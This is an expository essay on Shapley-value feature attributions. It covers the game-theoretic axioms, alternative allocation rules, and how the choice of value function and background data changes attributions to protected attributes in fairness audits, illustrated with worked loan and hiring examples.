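# Shapley-value attributions as fair allocation: how the value function shapes feature attribution and fairness findings

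## What is a Shapley value, and how do features become players?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the players who produced it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, and economists and political scientists have applied it ever since. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to divide a trained model's prediction among its input features. For example, the features might be a person's recorded characteristics, and the prediction the probability that she will repay a loan. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the de facto standard for explaining what models do.

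People who check models for discrimination use the same arithmetic to determine how much of a prediction, or of a difference between men's and women's predictions, to attribute to sex, race, or features that are correlated with them. The answer depends on what number the analyst decides to give each subset of features before dividing the total. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this decision "often the most consequential modelling choice" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods.

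### Games, coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. Any subset of N is a coalition, including the empty set ∅ and N itself. The value function gives each coalition a number, its worth, which is what its members would obtain by working together without anyone else. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, calls v by its older name, "characteristic function", and sets v(∅) = 0, as game theorists normally do. Many coalitions may never act on their own, but v must still give their worth. For example, if three partners have always run a shop together, v must include a figure for what any two of them would have earned.

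The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks i is the change in the coalition's value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Take two players. Player 1 alone earns 10, player 2 alone earns 20, and together they earn 50, so v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 10, v(2) = 20 and v(1,2) = 50. Cooperation produces 20 more than the two would earn apart, and the difficulty is who should get it. Suppose they join one at a time and each takes whatever their arrival adds:

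| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 |
| 2, then 1 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Whoever arrives last collects the entire surplus of 20, so using only one order would favour that player. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so player 1 gets 20 and player 2 gets 30, which is what each earns alone plus half of the surplus.

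### The general formula

With n players there are n! orders of joining. The Shapley value of player i is the average, over all of them, of what i adds on arrival. Many of these orders repeat the same marginal contribution, because the amount i adds depends on who is already there and not on the sequence in which they came. If the players ahead of i form the coalition S, they can arrive in |S|! sequences, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders this way gives the usual formula:

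φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single players, and 1/3 for the pair.

Each coalition size therefore receives the same total weight, 1/n. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, that a plain average over coalitions would instead give very small and very large ones hardly any weight when there are many players, because nearly all coalitions would have about n/2 members.

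One of their examples also shows that the weights are needed for the shares to add up to the total. Three parties hold 2, 1 and 1 seats, and a bill needs three votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it can't. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one in four of the six orders in which the parties can join, so its share is 2/3, and each small party gets 1/6. An unweighted average over coalitions would give 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4 when there is only 1 to divide.

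### Four axioms and one rule

Shapley argued that averaging over orders is the only method that satisfies a short list of requirements. The modern version of the list has four.

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole total. Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
2. Symmetry: players who always add the same amount get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
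3. Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
4. Additivity: if the worths in two games are summed, so are the shares. φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

The theorem of 1953 is that exactly one allocation rule satisfies all of these, and it is the formula above. (Shapley himself counted three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives his list, in which a single broader efficiency axiom also covers null players.)

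The proof starts with a game in which an amount c appears only when every member of some group T is present. Players outside T are null and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share c/|T|. Every game is a sum of such games, possibly with some negative amounts, so additivity fixes all the shares. The two-player game splits into 10 that needs only player 1, 20 that needs only player 2, and 20 that needs both. Player 1 therefore gets 10 + 10 = 20 and player 2 gets 20 + 10 = 30, as before.

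The argument for the Shapley value relies heavily on additivity, which Acharya and de Raaij concede is harder to defend than symmetry or the null player property. Hart reports that Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one can replace both additivity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement leads to the same rule. Whether any of these sets of axioms amounts to fairness in an ordinary or legal sense is a separate question.

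The axioms all concern how to divide the worths in v, and none restricts where those worths come from. Shapley listed among his inherited assumptions that characteristic functions represent games adequately. That might be a mild assumption for a firm with a profit record, but for a machine-learning model somebody has to invent v.

### From a model to a game

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that "machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." A game takes a set of players and returns a number, whereas a model f takes a complete row of values x, one for each feature, and returns a prediction f(x). To turn the model into a game, the analyst treats each feature as a player and defines v(S) as the prediction the model would make from the features in S alone.

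The value of the full coalition, v(N), is the model's prediction f(x). For the empty coalition, where the model has no information about the person, the natural choice is a baseline such as the average prediction over some reference records, rather than zero. The attributions φᵢ divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so efficiency means that f(x) = v(∅) + Σ φᵢ. Suppose that a lender's model predicts repayment with probability 0.70 on average and 0.55 for one applicant. The attributions must then sum to −0.15. Income might receive −0.20, length of employment +0.08 and postcode −0.03. A negative attribution means that the feature lowered this prediction relative to the baseline.

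The worth of a coalition is harder to compute when it contains only some of the features. The worth of {income}, for example, is the prediction from income alone, but the model needs a value in every column. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an old solution, called Shapley regression values, which trains a new model for every subset of features. This takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues object that the result is no longer quite an explanation of the original model. The common solution keeps the original model and uses a fill-in rule to supply the missing values. The analyst can draw them from background data without regard to the known features (marginal fill-in), draw them from their distribution given the known features (conditional fill-in), or let them respond to the known features according to a stated causal graph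 (causal fill-in).

For a linear model with marginal fill-in, Shapley values can be calculated by hand. If f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, the attribution of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), its coefficient times its difference from the average. This is because adding feature j to any coalition replaces its average value with its actual one, which shifts a linear model's output by the same amount whichever other features are present. If each year of education adds 3 points to a score, and an applicant has 14 years when the average is 12, the attribution of education is +6 points.

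### The three choices that define a game

An analyst who reports a Shapley attribution has chosen who the players are, what quantity they divide, and how to fill in absent players, even if the report doesn't mention these choices. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) similarly classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Choosing the Shapley value settles only how to summarise influence, so the analyst must still decide how to remove features and which model behaviour to analyse.

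The players are usually the columns of the data, though an analyst can merge several columns into one player or leave some out. Players don't have to be features. In *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), the players in the first stage of the calculation are groups of people, men and women, and features come in only at the second stage. Even a choice of players that seems minor can affect the results. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a sensitive feature and an exact duplicate of it. If one audit counts both features as players and another counts only the original, the two audits produce different attributions for what is effectively the same model.

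The target is the quantity to be divided. It can be one prediction, the model's error on one record, its accuracy over a dataset, or a gap between groups. Kumar and colleagues trace the use of Shapley values for feature importance back to 1987 work on linear regression, where the target was the share of variance that the regression explains. Changing the target changes what an attribution means. A feature that is pure noise can shift individual predictions without improving accuracy, so its attributions may be large when the target is a prediction but zero or negative when the target is accuracy.

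The fill-in rule then determines the worth of every coalition except the full one. Two analysts who agree on the model, the person, the players and the target can therefore still compute Shapley values for different games if they use different fill-in rules.

### Local and global attributions

An attribution is local if the target belongs to one case, such as a single applicant's score, and global if the target describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A lender explaining a refusal needs a local attribution, while a regulator asking what drives the model in general needs a global one.

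Averaging the local attributions of predictions does not give a useful global attribution. In the linear formula above, the average of xⱼ − E[xⱼ] over the data is zero, so every feature would appear irrelevant. Averaging the absolute values avoids this, but the results no longer divide any stated total among the features.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) changes the target instead. Its method, SAGE, defines the worth of S as the drop in expected loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) when the model uses the features in S rather than giving everyone the mean prediction. The attributions sum to the model's total predictive power. Averaging does work here because, by additivity, each SAGE value equals the average of local attributions whose target is the loss on a single record.

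### SHAP and the cost of exact answers

Most people learn about Shapley values through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced and which is also the name of a popular software package. They observed that six existing explanation methods approximate a prediction by a baseline plus one number per feature. They then used uniqueness results from game theory to show that, once the rule for missing features is fixed, only the Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable. One of these conditions, local accuracy, is the same as efficiency.

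Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional fill-in. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent to keep the computation manageable, so in practice it estimates the marginal version. Kumar and colleagues describe this mismatch between definition and algorithm for several methods. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "used SHAP" alone whether the attributions come from the conditional or the marginal game.

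Computing Shapley values exactly becomes impractical with many features because d features form 2^d coalitions. Twenty features form 1,048,576. If the analyst fills in the absent values from 100 background records, explaining one person's score takes over 100 million model evaluations, and each additional feature doubles that number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient exact method for all games, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

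In practice, software estimates Shapley values by sampling. It can draw random orders in which features join and average their marginal contributions, or, as Kernel SHAP does, fit a weighted linear regression to the worths of a sample of coalitions. For linear models and decision trees, specialised algorithms exploit the model's structure and, with marginal fill-in, need no sampling of coalitions. Researchers are still improving the general estimators. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* presents OddSHAP, which fits only the part of the value function that changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, because the rest doesn't affect the shares. More samples reduce the estimation error, but if the value function is unsuitable, even a perfect estimator returns the wrong quantity.

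### Protected attributes, proxies and group fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which unfair treatment is assessed. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, postcode is a proxy for race, so a lender whose model uses postcode can treat racial groups very differently even if the model doesn't include race. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the refusal of services to whole districts, as the classic case.

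Three criteria for comparing groups recur in this literature. A is the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1, Y is the actual outcome, and Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no prediction, where 1 means yes. The formulas are those in Amri-Jouidel and colleagues.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap.

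Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people with the same actual outcome, the two groups must have the same chance of a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be equally reliable in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

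These criteria can conflict even when a model is perfect. Suppose that each group has 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay, and that the model approves exactly those people. Equalised odds and predictive parity both hold, but the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. The lender could close it by approving 50 applicants from each group, which means rejecting 10 in group 0 who would repay and accepting 10 in group 1 who will default. The true positive rates are then 83% and 100%, the false positive rates are 0% and 17%, and approved applicants repay in 100% and 80% of cases. Demographic parity now holds, but the other two criteria fail. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues cite impossibility results under which a classifier cannot in general satisfy equalised odds, demographic parity and a stricter relative of predictive parity all at once, and they treat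 the choice among them as an ethical one. For an analyst using Shapley values, the choice also determines which gap is divided among the features, because each criterion defines a different one.

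## In what sense is a Shapley allocation fair?

Researchers who write about Shapley attributions use the word "fair" in two senses. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua et al., 2026) calls an attribution fair when it divides a total according to the four axioms. People who audit models for discrimination call a model fair when it treats people or groups justly, which they might check with demographic parity or equalised odds. An attribution can be fair in the first sense even when the model it describes is unfair in the second.

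### A fair allocation for a discriminating model

Suppose a lender's model has one feature, sex, and approves every man and no woman. Half of the people in the background data are men, so the average prediction is 0.5. For a woman the prediction is 0, so the attribution to sex is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

This attribution satisfies every axiom, even though the demographic parity gap is 100 percentage points. Efficiency holds because sex, the only player, receives the whole difference from the baseline. Symmetry and the null-player axiom hold trivially, because there is no second player and sex is not a null player. Additivity holds because the share is v(N) − v(∅), and these differences add when games are added.

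The attribution is also accurate, since sex accounts for the entire decision. But the arithmetic would be the same if the feature were a record of past defaults. Objecting to the model requires a further premise, from law or ethics, that lenders should not decide by sex.

The Shapley value takes the worth of each coalition as given, a limit it had before anyone applied it to models. Hart describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. The formula is the same whether the players are dividing wages or stolen goods.

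An accurate attribution can still be useful evidence for a moral judgement. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that developers have no agreed way to judge a model's behaviour from Shapley values, so they rely on their own interpretation. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

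### The axioms when the players are features

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Partners dividing a profit need this because all the money has to go to somebody, but a prediction isn't paid out to features, so efficiency needs a different justification here. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that it is the critical axiom for explaining models because it ties the attributions to the quantity being studied. If an auditor divides a gap of 20 percentage points among features, efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to all 20 points.

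A drawback of efficiency is that joint effects must be divided among individual features. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. With two features, a person whose values are 1 and 10 gets a prediction of 10. If only one value is known, the expected prediction is 0, so whichever feature is added second is credited with the whole 10. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 5. Someone with values of 2 and 5 would get the same attributions. For people who only want to rank features, efficiency may be unnecessary. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules without it have often done better in practical tests.

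Symmetry has obvious moral appeal when the players are people: two partners who always add the same amount have equal claims. Features have no claims. According to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), symmetry means that features which are equally informative about the prediction get equal attributions. If sex and a form of address such as "Mr" or "Ms" are equally informative, they must split the credit, even if an auditor thinks that one of them is the source of the other. (The rule in the paper's title drops symmetry so that causes can come before their effects.)

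The null-player axiom guarantees zero attribution only for a feature that never changes v, so a feature the model ignores can still receive credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example with two features, x and y, and the model f = y². Nearly all records have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. One very rare record has x = 5 and y = 5, which gives a prediction of 25. With conditional fill-in, knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify this record and predict 25. Each feature therefore receives half of the difference between 25 and the average, or 11.25, although the model never uses x. The axiom still holds because x changes v and so is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model is sensitive to a forbidden feature.

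### The dispute over additivity

Among the axioms, Kumar and colleagues object mainly to additivity. They argue that the sum of two games isn't especially meaningful, and quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two."

Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving null players nothing and splitting the total equally among everyone else. If income adds 9 points to a linear score and length of employment adds 1, this rule gives them 5 each, which is useless. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary if attributions are to be meaningful for linear models. They object that the Shapley value is equally uninformative about the multiplying model above, where it also gives 5 and 5. I think this is a fair criticism of the claim that Shapley values suit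 every kind of model, but a weaker case for giving up additivity, since the alternative rule does no better on the multiplying model.

A practical defence of additivity is that many models are sums. *Asymmetric Shapley values* notes that, with additivity, the attributions for a weighted combination of models are the same weighted combination of their attributions. If a bank averages two models, and income receives −0.10 in one and −0.20 in the other, income receives −0.15 in the average. Without additivity, the figure for the average could lie outside that range. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly argue that attributions force a function into additive form, so they should at least preserve the additive structure it already has. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use additivity to show that, when comparing groups, dividing each group's figure among the features and then subtracting gives the same result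 as dividing the difference directly.

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the Shapley value without assuming additivity, which follows as a consequence. It instead assumes strong monotonicity, which means that a player's share must not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises. When a model is retrained, for example, the feature income can't lose credit if it adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) bases its treatment of feature attribution on this version of the theorem.

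Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a given game even when they are applied only to its subgames, which involve only some of the players, and to the games formed by adding and subtracting those subgames. This answers a sceptic who might say that axioms comparing games are irrelevant to an analyst with one model, and therefore one game.

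Li and colleagues make a newer case against additivity, based on rankings. They score a ranking by adding players one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and summing the worths of the coalitions formed along the way. A good ranking puts helpful players first and so produces a large sum. A random search quickly found two four-player games for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but the Shapley ranking of the game formed by adding them is the worst possible. This happens because many changes to the worths cancel out in the Shapley shares but change which ranking is best.

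Their alternatives approximate v by giving each player a fixed number of points, and most of them measure the error in a way that makes the rule nonlinear. In tests on decision-tree models for 12 datasets, a nonlinear rule had the best average score on 10. The improvement was about 40% on one dataset but under 1% on several others, and no single rule was best on every dataset. These results help in choosing which features to examine first, but they are of little help in dividing a fairness gap, where the sizes of the shares matter as well as their order.

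### What the uniqueness theorem proves

The 1953 theorem proves that exactly one allocation satisfies the four axioms for a given v, but it doesn't determine which v to use. In the example with f = y², conditional fill-in gives x and y 11.25 each. Marginal fill-in gives x nothing and y the full 22.5, because x no longer provides information about y. Both results are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms, but for different games.

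If an analyst has an independent reason for choosing a particular v, the uniqueness theorem still determines how to divide the total, provided that the axioms are acceptable. Sundararajan and Najmi's conclusion that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" is therefore too strong, but the theorem can't support the claim that SHAP gives the only fair explanation of a model. Il Idrissi and colleagues say more precisely that the axioms govern only how worths are aggregated, and that no allocation can correct a poorly chosen value function. They recommend choosing the quantity of interest first, then the value function, and then the allocation rule.

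### Other allocation rules

The choice of rule can still matter. Suppose a model takes three features, income, length of employment and sex, but ignores sex. With marginal fill-in, income alone is worth 6 points above the average score, employment alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 18. Adding sex to any coalition does not change its value.

Income adds 6 if it comes before employment and 18 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 12. Employment adds 12 if it comes after income and 0 if it comes before, so it gets 6, and sex gets 0. The equal surplus rule first gives each feature what it is worth alone, which is 6 for income and 0 for the other two. It then divides the remaining 12 points equally, so income ends up with 10 and employment and sex with 4 each.

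| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity | Income, employment, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes | 12, 6, 0 |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | yes | yes | 12, 6, 0 |
| Equal surplus | yes | yes | no | yes | 10, 4, 4 |
| Solidarity | yes | yes | no | yes | 8.33, 5.83, 3.83 |
| Weber and Harsanyi sets | yes | not in general | yes | yes, with fixed weights | from 6, 12, 0 to 18, 0, 0 |

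Equal surplus and Shapley always agree when there are two players. With three or more they can differ, because equal surplus doesn't use the values of intermediate-sized coalitions and so can't reflect which players produced the surplus. Here it attributes 4 points to sex in a model that doesn't use sex.

The solidarity value does something similar by design. A player who joins a coalition receives the average of all its members' marginal contributions, so someone who is unable to contribute still gets a share. This could be a reason to prefer the rule when dividing something among people, but in an audit, giving a share to a feature that contributes nothing would produce a false accusation. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues nevertheless include both rules in a majority vote among five rules on census data.

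Equal surplus is attractive because it needs few evaluations of the value function v. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, count n + 2, which is 22 for 20 features, compared with over a million for exact Shapley values. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes equal surplus and two other fast rules as common baselines.

Hiraki and colleagues' own rule, ESENSC, averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. It then spreads any remainder over the features for which either amount is nonzero. This restores the null-player property, and in the example it gives the Shapley shares of 12, 6 and 0. With four or more features, ESENSC can differ from the Shapley value. Since it keeps the other three axioms, it must then break additivity. It can also give zero to a feature that matters only in coalitions of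 intermediate size, which is a risk if that feature is a protected attribute.

Rules designed for sharing profits can fail when contributions have different signs. Suppose one feature alone lowers a prediction by 3, another alone raises it by 2, and together they raise it by 1. Dividing the total in proportion to the stand-alone amounts gives +3 to the first feature and −2 to the second, which reverses the sign of each feature's stand-alone effect. The Shapley values are −2 and +3, which keep the original signs.

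The Banzhaf value is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions. It matches the Shapley value in the example because no effect there involves more than two features, but in the three-party parliament described earlier its shares add to 5/4. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, explain that the weights in such rules reflect an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) questions the Shapley value's reliance on orders, since a record that lists sex before age describes the same person as one that lists age before sex. This is a good objection to justifying the Shapley value with a story about players arriving one by one, but the axioms lead to the same formula without that story.

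The worths are often estimates, so how much their errors change the shares also matters. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) finds that the Banzhaf value is the most robust of the semivalues, the family that keeps the usual axioms except efficiency. Among rules that average over orders and so preserve efficiency, the Shapley value is the most robust.

Il Idrissi and colleagues point to two larger families of allocation rules that include the Shapley value. The Weber set contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders of joining, with any probabilities for the orders. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value. Rules in the Harsanyi set divide each coalition's dividend among its members, where the dividend is what the coalition produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally,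 but other rules in the set may not. In the example, income has a dividend of 6 and the pair of income and employment has a dividend of 12. Income could therefore receive anything from 6 to 18 points under rules that satisfy every axiom except symmetry.

Another example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows how the allocation rule can affect a proxy's share. They divide up the variance of predictions from a model that adds two independent features, X₁ and X₂, with equal variances. The model doesn't use a third feature, X₃, which has correlation ρ with X₁. With a conditional value function, the Shapley shares of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 0.5(1 − ρ²/2), 0.5 and ρ²/4, or 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16 when ρ = 0.8. The proportional marginal effects rule gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

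Il Idrissi and colleagues count this as a success, because X₃ is spurious. But if X₃ is sex and X₁ is a proxy for it, an auditor might disagree, because only the share of 0.16 shows that the predictions carry information about sex.

### Models with several outputs

Some models predict several things at once, such as whether an applicant will repay and how much she can afford to borrow. Software usually computes separate Shapley values for each output. Biccari and colleagues proved that the four axioms require this separation when each coalition's worth is a list of numbers and the axioms apply to the whole list.

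The argument is similar to the original uniqueness proof, which builds every game from simple games in which an amount appears only when every member of a group is present. If that amount belongs to one output, the members' equal shares must add up to it in that same output, so no credit can move to another output.

An analyst who wants a single attribution across repayment and loan size must therefore give up an axiom or first combine the outputs into one number. Biccari and colleagues mention weighted versions of efficiency and preferences over outputs as possible ways to do this. The weights would express how much a wrongly refused loan matters compared with one that is too small. That is a question about justice to applicants, and the axioms don't settle it.

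## How does the treatment of absent features change an attribution?

The choice of fill-in rule can determine whether a protected attribute appears to have played any part in a prediction.

### Single-baseline, marginal and conditional fill-in

In *RKHS-SHAP*, Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) write the usual value functions in one general form. The features in the coalition S keep the person's own values, x_S. The analyst draws values for the remaining features, R, from a reference distribution, runs the model on the completed rows, and averages the predictions. The three most common rules differ only in the reference distribution:

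- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). All the missing values come from one reference record, b.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The missing values come from randomly chosen background records, whatever x_S is.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. The missing values come from the distribution among people who share the known values x_S.

Marginal fill-in is equivalent to using each background record in turn as the baseline and averaging the resulting attributions. When the background data represent the same population, marginal and conditional fill-in divide the same total, because they assign the same values to the empty and full coalitions. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree on the coalitions in between only if the features are independent.

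The choice of a single baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give an example of a linear model of height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 if the data record men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match. The attributions differ even though the two models make identical predictions, because the baseline represents a man in one and a woman in the other. Using the average record as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but that record is half male and half female, which matches nobody in the data.

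Sundararajan and Najmi list other definitions that researchers have used. Some drew absent features uniformly and independently, and others drew each column separately from its own distribution. The second method differs from marginal fill-in, which draws all the missing values from one record, and can even give a different total to divide. Let f = x₁x₂, and suppose half of the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Drawing whole records gives an average prediction of 0.5. Drawing the columns separately produces (1, 1) only a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. For a person whose values are both 1, the total to divide is therefore 0.5 with whole records and 0.75 with separate columns.

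Integrated Gradients, another method on their list, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the person's values, instead of switching them on one at a time, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, a baseline of (0, 0) and a person with values of 5 and 1, it gives 180 and 36, whereas single-baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46.

### One job applicant, two answers

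An employer uses a model with two input features, A and B, to decide whom to interview. A is a protected attribute, and B is 1 for members of a sports club and 0 for everyone else. Membership is a proxy for A because 450 of the 500 applicants with A = 1 are members, compared with 50 of the 500 with A = 0. The model outputs B, so the employer interviews every member and nobody else.

One applicant has A = 1 and B = 1, and the model invites her. These are the worths of all the coalitions for her prediction:

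| Coalition | Single baseline (A = 0, B = 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no features known, the average prediction is 0.5, because half of all applicants are members. Once B is known, the prediction is 1, whatever the value of A. Marginal and conditional fill-in differ only for {A}. Marginal fill-in sets A to 1 but still draws B from all applicants, so the average prediction remains 0.5. Conditional fill-in draws B only from applicants with A = 1, 90% of whom are members, so the average prediction rises to 0.9.

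The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two orders of joining:

| Order of joining | Marginal: A adds | Marginal: B adds | Conditional: A adds | Conditional: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| B, then A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both pairs of attributions sum to 0.5, but marginal fill-in assigns none of that total to the protected attribute, while conditional fill-in assigns it 40%. The marginal figures reflect which columns the model uses, and the conditional figures reflect what each column reveals about the output.

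The conditional share of A depends on how good a proxy B is for A. If p is the probability that an applicant with A = 1 is a member, and half of all applicants are still members, A receives (p − 0.5)/2. This is 0 when membership is unrelated to A. When membership predicts A perfectly, it is 0.25, and A and B split the total equally even though the model uses only B.

For another applicant, with A = 1 and B = 0, the model's output is 0 and the total is −0.5. Marginal fill-in gives 0 to A and −0.5 to B, while conditional fill-in gives +0.2 to A and −0.7 to B. Knowing only that A = 1 raises her expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, so learning that B = 0 then lowers it by 0.9 rather than 0.5. An explanation sent to this applicant could therefore list her protected attribute as a point in her favour, even though the model never used it.

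### Two meanings of "interventional"

Many papers call marginal fill-in "interventional". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) writes this method's value function as E[f(x) | do(S)]. In causal inference, the do-operator means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) use the same name and notation, though the second paper adds "marginal" in brackets.

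In these papers, an analyst intervenes by changing the numbers that enter the model, setting A = 1 in its column and leaving the other columns as they were. But the same notation can describe causal fill-in, where the intervention changes the characteristic itself and the other features respond according to a causal graph. If A influences who joins the club, and nothing else connects A and B, then setting A = 1 in the world makes membership 90% likely. E[f | do(A = 1)] is therefore 0.5 under the first reading and 0.9 under the second, and the attribution of A is 0 and 0.2 respectively.

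Chen and colleagues explain that the two readings coincide if the causal graph has no links among the features, and they prefer the name "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity. The documentation for the SHAP software package says that its "interventional" option handles dependencies "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", but the user supplies only background data, not a causal graph. A reader who sees "interventional" in an audit should check whether changing one feature in the calculation can change the others. If it can't, the method is marginal fill-in.

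### Background data and the total to be divided

An attribution compares a person with the background data, so it depends on who is in them. Here is the invited applicant, with A = 1 and B = 1, compared with four different groups:

| Background data | Average prediction | Total to divide | Marginal: A, B | Conditional: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |
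| Only A = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| Only A = 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0, 0.9 | undefined |
| Only B = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, the model invites everyone in the background data. The applicant's prediction equals the average, so there is nothing to divide and both features get zero. The zeros are correct for a comparison with other club members, because the model treated her the same as them. It would be a serious mistake to read them as evidence that club membership doesn't matter.

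Comparing her only with others who have A = 1 also reduces the attribution of A to zero under both rules, because A doesn't vary in the background data. The same would happen with a model that used A directly. The lender discussed earlier, which approves every man and no woman, would produce attributions of zero for a woman compared only with other women. If everyone in the background data has A = 0, conditional fill-in fails because nobody in the data shares her value of A.

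Restricting the comparison can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an applicant refused a loan may want to hear only about things she can change, such as getting a high school diploma. An analyst can arrange this by choosing a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, such as age. Each matched feature then gets an attribution of exactly zero, because replacing a value with the same value has no effect. This explanation may suit the applicant, but an auditor can't use it to check for age discrimination, because age would get zero even if the model relied on it.

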